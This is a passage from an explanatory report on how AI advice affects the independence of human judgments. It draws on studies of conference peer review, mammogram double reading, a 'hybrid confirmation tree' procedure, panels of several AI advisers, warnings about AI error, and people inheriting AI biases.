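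Allowing limited AI use made reviews 5.5 to 7% longer and changed little else. Papers under the ban had an acceptance rate of 27.0% and an average score of 3.31 on a six-point scale, compared with 26.5% and 3.32 for the others. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that AI help changed the structure and focus of reviews at two conferences without directly changing the evaluations.

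The trial does not contradict Gusev's results, because it did not measure whether reviewers raised the same problems. Three reviewers' average score can be the same whether they all make the same criticism or each make a different one.

The spread of papers' average scores is a rough test of whether reviewers' ratings converged. If reviewers of the same paper agreed more, high and low scores would offset each other less often, and the averages would spread further apart. Their standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the looser rule, so there is no sign of convergence. But if language models also lead reviewers to avoid extreme scores, as Sharma and colleagues found, that would narrow the spread, and the two effects could cancel out.

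The rules also changed reviewers' behaviour less than the organisers intended. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule said they had used one in a forbidden way. Among sampled reviews, a detector classified 59% as human-written for papers moved to the ban, compared with 37% for papers under the looser rule.

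Those rates let us estimate how much difference the trial could have shown. If reviewers of the same paper decide independently whether to use AI, both would use it in about 0.41² = 17% of pairs under the ban and 0.63² = 40% under the looser rule. Gusev's gap for ICML was 4.0 points, so average overlap should differ between the two rules by only about 0.23 × 4.0 = 0.9 points. Only the organisers could look for this difference by applying Gusev's method to the randomised papers, because public records do not show which rule each reviewer followed.

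How reviewers use a model matters as much as whether they use one. Among surveyed reviewers who used one, 74% used it to polish their own text and 67% to help them understand the paper. Polishing need not affect which problems a reviewer raises. Asking a model to explain the paper could influence what a reviewer notices, though the reviewer still has to find the faults. Under the looser rule, 15% of all reviewers asked a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which is the most direct way for one model's opinion to reach several reviews.

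Area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, also use these tools. Of those who answered the survey, 47% had used a language model, often to summarise the reviewers' views. If a summary emphasises the points the model would have made itself, it could leave out a criticism that only one reviewer noticed. But chairs do not seem to let the model decide for them. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR papers, it recommended accepting 19% of the papers, whereas the chairs had accepted 47%.

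### Second readers who can see the first decision

Readers of mammograms influenced one another before AI arrived. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues studied data on 1,119,191 women in England (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021). For about a third of them, the computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second. At a woman's first screen, when the first reader wanted to recall her for further tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not want to recall her, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not the decision was visible.

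Second readers seem to have copied some of the first reader's recalls, but not to have been reassured when the first reader saw nothing wrong. The second finding is less certain. Very few of the women whom the first reader did not recall had cancer, so an effect on missed cancers could be too small to change the overall figure.

When two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a group makes the final decision, so a second reader who copies a mistaken recall can remove that check. After arbitration, 20.6% of recalled women had cancer when the first decision had been visible, compared with 22.1% when it had been hidden. The programme found cancer in about the same share of all screened women either way. Some of the difference probably comes from differences between screening centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women when their decisions were hidden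 from the second reader, whose decision had not yet been made and so could not have influenced them.

The second reader's trust in the first also affects how often they agree. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first opinion. Average agreement between readers (kappa) was 0.58. It was higher when the first reader had more experience than the second, and lower when the second had more. Pairs with high agreement did not find noticeably fewer cancers, but many pairs had read too few mammograms for a reliable comparison. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 would also send about 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with 0.4.

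### When the first reader is an AI

Readers may follow an AI too often if they regard it as an experienced colleague, or reject its correct findings if they distrust it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 French women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each woman, they saw marks made by either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random, and could accept, remove or add marks. The researchers judged each breast separately.

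| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's accuracy alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy after the second reader | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Healthy breasts the first reader cleared | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Agreement between first and second reader | 80.3% | 92.8% |

Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, because the AI was a much weaker first reader. The researchers had set its threshold to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised far more false alarms. The second reader improved accuracy by 6.8 points after the AI and by only 0.5 after a radiologist, so the lower final accuracy is not evidence that an AI first reader damages the check.

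To separate the two effects, Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reading was equally right or wrong. Among these cases, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Radiologists may have examined the AI's marks more critically, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of its marks on harmless large calcifications, which radiologists easily recognise, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses.

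The study's published detection rates also allow an estimate of how often both readers missed a cancer. They imply that second readers judged a breast with cancer 196 times after the AI and 172 times after a radiologist, and that the final decision missed the cancer 29 and 16 times, respectively. In 13 of the 29 misses, the AI had marked the cancer and the second reader had removed the mark. Both readers therefore missed the cancer 16 times in each group, which is 8% of cases with the AI first and 9% with a radiologist first.

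In this small sample, an AI first reader did not lead to more shared misses. The second readers stayed fairly independent of the AI, but partly by rejecting some of its correct findings. No second reader removed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. The wrong rejections added new errors, which made the readers' errors less like the AI's. The same happens when judges override a risk score in the wrong cases.

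Second readers also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they were told whether that reader was an AI or a radiologist (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they were not told). All of them had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand, and knew the first reading could be the AI's even when the researchers concealed its source. Readers in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, may be less alert than those in the study. The study's affiliations include Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

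### AI as a separate reader

A screening programme can also have the AI read the mammograms separately and compare its decision with the radiologist's only after both have been made. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, using 275,900 past screening examinations from Britain and Hungary. They kept the first radiologist's decision, which nobody else had influenced, and replaced the second radiologist's with the AI's.

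The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but total human workload fell by 30% to 45%, depending on how many people take part in arbitration. In Britain, the combined readings caught 83.9% of cancers, compared with 86.1% for two radiologists, and recalled the same share of women. The study had set 10% as the largest acceptable loss. Several of its authors worked for Kheiron, the AI's maker.

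The extra disagreement partly reflects greater independence, because the original second readers could look at the first decision and the AI could not. But a less accurate reader also disagrees more often, so the arbitration rate alone does not show that the AI's errors were usefully different from the first reader's.

The simulation probably understates what a separate AI can contribute. When the AI flagged a woman for recall whom both radiologists had cleared, the simulation used the radiologists' decision, because there was no record of what arbitration would have decided. It therefore didn't count any cancer that the AI found and both radiologists missed. Research cited by Sossavi and colleagues suggests that such cases exist, since it found that AI tends to overlook very small lesions without calcifications, while radiologists more often miss larger, calcified ones.

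Sossavi and colleagues also describe a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that used AI as a separate reader in a working screening programme. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI left the number of detected cancers about the same and increased arbitration by 38%. A later analysis found that the arbitrators gave the AI's findings less weight than a radiologist's. An independent judgment can therefore have too little influence on the final decision.

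There is little direct evidence on the errors two radiologists would share if both saw the same AI output. The earlier estimates from the Singapore mammogram study suggest that readers' errors overlap about as much with AI as without it, but the inexperienced radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues were usually wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

If two radiologists both see the AI's output for a mammogram and both accept a wrong "nothing found", the case doesn't go to arbitration because they agree. A radiologist who hasn't seen the output can't copy its mistake, and if she disagrees with it, an arbiter reviews the case.

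## Whether procedure can keep judgments separate

Some of the convergence described in earlier sections may come from showing people the AI's answer too early, rather than from using AI itself. If so, an institution could keep its AI system and still get independent judgments by having people decide before they see its answer. This would help less if people and AI systems make the same mistakes even when they judge separately.

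### The hybrid confirmation tree

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Julian Berger and colleagues describe a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same yes-or-no case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. At least one person has therefore approved every final answer, which matters where the law requires human oversight.

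Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right with probability ha. The first person is right, the AI wrong and the second person right with probability h(1 − a)h. The first person is wrong, and the AI and the second person right, with probability (1 − h)ah. These are the only ways to reach the right answer, so:

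accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826. That is better than the AI alone (0.8) or a majority vote of three people (0.784). It also takes less work. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so the procedure needs an average of 1.38 people per case. A majority vote needs 2.42, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

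### Judging separately or seeing the advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. They reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. They simulated the procedure by combining the AI's answers with the recorded answers of every possible pair of unaided people. Nobody in these studies had followed the procedure itself.

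The separate procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% of cases for classifying book reviews and in 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews.

Explaining the AI's advice did not usually eliminate the separate procedure's advantage in accuracy. In four of the datasets, some people saw reasons for the AI's answers, and the separate procedure was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all from the hotel reviews. Unaided people judged those reviews correctly only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgment was little better than chance.

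People who saw advice mostly kept their own answers. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, a difference of only 14 points. In some of the studies, they had recorded an answer just before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. In the separate procedure, by contrast, the second person gave the same answer as the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which the AI was right.

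The next table applies the 34% and 80% figures to the earlier example, still assuming independent errors. It shows how many of 100 cases end with the right answer.

| | One person, no advice | One person who sees the advice | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 cases the AI gets right | 56 | 64 | 73 |
| The 20 cases the AI gets wrong | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| All 100 cases | 70 | 75 | 83 |

To match the separate procedure, people who saw the advice would have to accept right advice about 64% of the time instead of 34%, while still rejecting 80% of wrong advice.

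### When the AI is wrong

The separate procedure has a serious weakness when the AI is wrong. In the ten datasets, it was 11.9 points less accurate than showing people the advice in those cases, but 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time on average. If those two gaps stayed the same, it would be more accurate overall with any AI that was right more than about 53% of the time. But the weakness matters to the many institutions that involve people in decisions specifically to catch the AI's mistakes.

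The procedure itself causes part of this loss. To overrule a wrong AI, the first person must disagree with it and the second must then side with the first. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in only 49% of cases. One person who sees the wrong advice only has to be right at first and then keep that answer. If they keep a correct answer 80% of the time, this happens in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8).

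The rest of the loss probably comes from errors that people and the AI share. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person was right in only 47% of cases, compared with 71% when the AI was right and the first person wrong. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the second person should have done at least as well when the AI was wrong. But the second person gave the AI's wrong answer slightly more than half the time, without having seen it.

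The overall rates of disagreement show the same overlap. They imply that unaided people were right in about 69% of cases. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, both would have been wrong in about 7% of cases, but both were wrong in about 10%.

Hiding the AI's answer can remove only the correlation between errors that the advice would have added. People and the AI can still make the same mistake when a case misleads both, as some cases did in the trial with Spanish family doctors, or when the AI has learned the mistake from human decisions.

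*The hybrid confirmation tree* extends the formula to correlated errors, which makes it possible to estimate their effect. The next table uses the same accuracies as before, 70% and 80%. In the right-hand column, the first person has an error consistency of 0.3 with the AI and with each of the other people. The others' errors overlap with one another only because each partly matches the first person's.

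| Share of all cases | Independent errors | Error consistency of 0.3 with the first person |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority of three people is right | 78.4% | 74.1% |
| Separate procedure is right | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| First person and AI agree on the wrong answer | 6.0% | 11.7% |

With correlated errors, the separate procedure still beats three people but no longer beats the AI alone. If the procedure is meant as a check, the last row matters most. The share of mistakes that pass without further review nearly doubles, because nobody else looks at a case when the first person and the AI agree.

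Results from six real datasets fit this pattern. In all six, the separate procedure was more accurate than a three-person majority vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but less accurate than the AI alone. It used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the majority vote. People and the AI agreed more often than they would by chance, though in five datasets people agreed even more with one another. An AI can therefore be a more independent second judge than another person, though not a fully independent one.

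The choice of the second person also matters. In *Beyond AI advice*, people in the lowest third for unaided accuracy did 17 points better in the separate procedure than with advice when the second person came from the top third. When the second person also came from the lowest third, they did about one point worse than with advice. An institution with few experts could therefore reserve them for cases where a junior colleague and the AI disagree, but the experts would then never see the cases where both make the same mistake.

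### Several AI advisers instead of one

An institution that keeps showing people AI advice could try to get them to rely less on any single answer. *More Isn't Always Better* tested whether several AI advisers would help. In its main experiment, 260 people predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They recorded an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

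Three advisers were better than one for predicting income (73.7% against 70.6% accuracy) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%), but not clearly better for reoffending. Five were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's answers.

People found it hard to disagree with a panel of three AIs when it was unanimous. On the income task, people who were right at first kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs contradicted them, but 60% of the time when one AI agreed with them. A single dissenting AI had a similar effect on the other two tasks. But unanimity also helped people accept good advice. When they were wrong and the panel was right, they switched to its answer 90% of the time if it was unanimous and 46% of the time if it was not.

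Three AIs that are each right 70% of the time would be right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree, if their errors were independent. But these AIs had learned from the same data, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence. If several people see the same panel agree on a wrong answer, many of them may abandon a correct answer for it.

The researchers didn't choose the cases on which the panel agreed. People may have felt least sure about the cases that misled all three AIs, so the dissenter may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to show people any disagreement among AI systems instead of only the majority's answer.

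### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easier to add than extra advisers, but they leave the AI's answer in view, unlike reviewing one's own estimates in pairs. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common, as if diagnosing a disease. An AI suggested an answer for each of the 60 images. It was right on 50, but always wrong on one kind of image, in which 60% of the cells were one colour.

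In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who had read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong made errors on 13% of those images, compared with 20% for people who had read that 80% were right and 29% for people who had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the images with AI help. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

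The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without AI. This time the warning made little difference. Warned participants were wrong on 32% of the images where the AI erred, and unwarned participants on 35%. Participants without AI were wrong on 4% of those images. At those rates, two warned participants would both get one of these images wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for two participants without AI.

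Participants followed the AI despite knowing it could be wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used it said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers to reject. A warning about the kind of image on which the AI failed might have worked better, but an institution can give one only after it has found the problem.

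### What people learn from an AI

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer protects people from the influence of that answer, but not from what they have learned from its earlier answers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments that tested this with 1,401 participants in total. In one experiment, people saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad than happy.

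An initial set of participants called 53% of the groups of faces they saw sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI on their answers, and it exaggerated this slight bias, calling 65% sad. The same type of AI showed almost no bias when trained on the correct answers. Fifty new participants then judged 150 groups on their own and another 300 with the biased AI. For those 300, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

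The AI still changed their judgments. They called 49.9% of the groups sad when they worked alone. When they worked with the AI, they called 56.3% sad before seeing its answer, and that share reached 61.4% in the last 50 groups. Participants who saw another person's answers instead of the AI's showed no such change.

The participants were all learning the same bias, so their errors moved in the same direction. Two of them could judge a new group of faces separately and both wrongly call it sad because of that bias. Glickman and Sharot did not measure how often this happened.

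In the confirmation tree, staff who learn the AI's answer after each case are in much the same position as these participants, and their first judgments may gradually move toward the AI's. The institution could keep the AI's answers from them, or choose a second person who rarely works with the system. Neither Glickman and Sharot nor Berger and colleagues tested these precautions.

People can also keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used the same coloured-cell task as in their later work on warnings. In one experiment, people with AI help were wrong on 35% of the images where the AI erred. Once they lost this help, they were still wrong on 18% of such images, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. Those who had used the AI also leaned toward its bias on images with equal numbers of dark and light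 cells, for which it had never given advice.

Practising without AI first did not stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions. In another experiment, people who began alone made errors on 7% of the critical images, but on 37% once the AI was on, even though they had already shown that they could do the task.

The later experiments give weak evidence that warnings reduce what people carry over from the AI. In the third experiment, after the AI was off, people who had read the warning were wrong on 15% of the critical images, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. In the first two experiments,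 warnings also made no significant difference to how people judged the images with equal numbers of each colour.

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, and Glickman and Sharot note that nobody knows how long the effects last. Most participants were students or people recruited online, who had no experience of the task. Professionals have more knowledge to set against an AI's bias, but they may use the same system for years.

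People can learn good habits from an AI in the same way. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people to estimate what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. After people worked with an accurate algorithm, their own estimates were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points, down from 15.0, even though they again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage made them overestimate it too. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.
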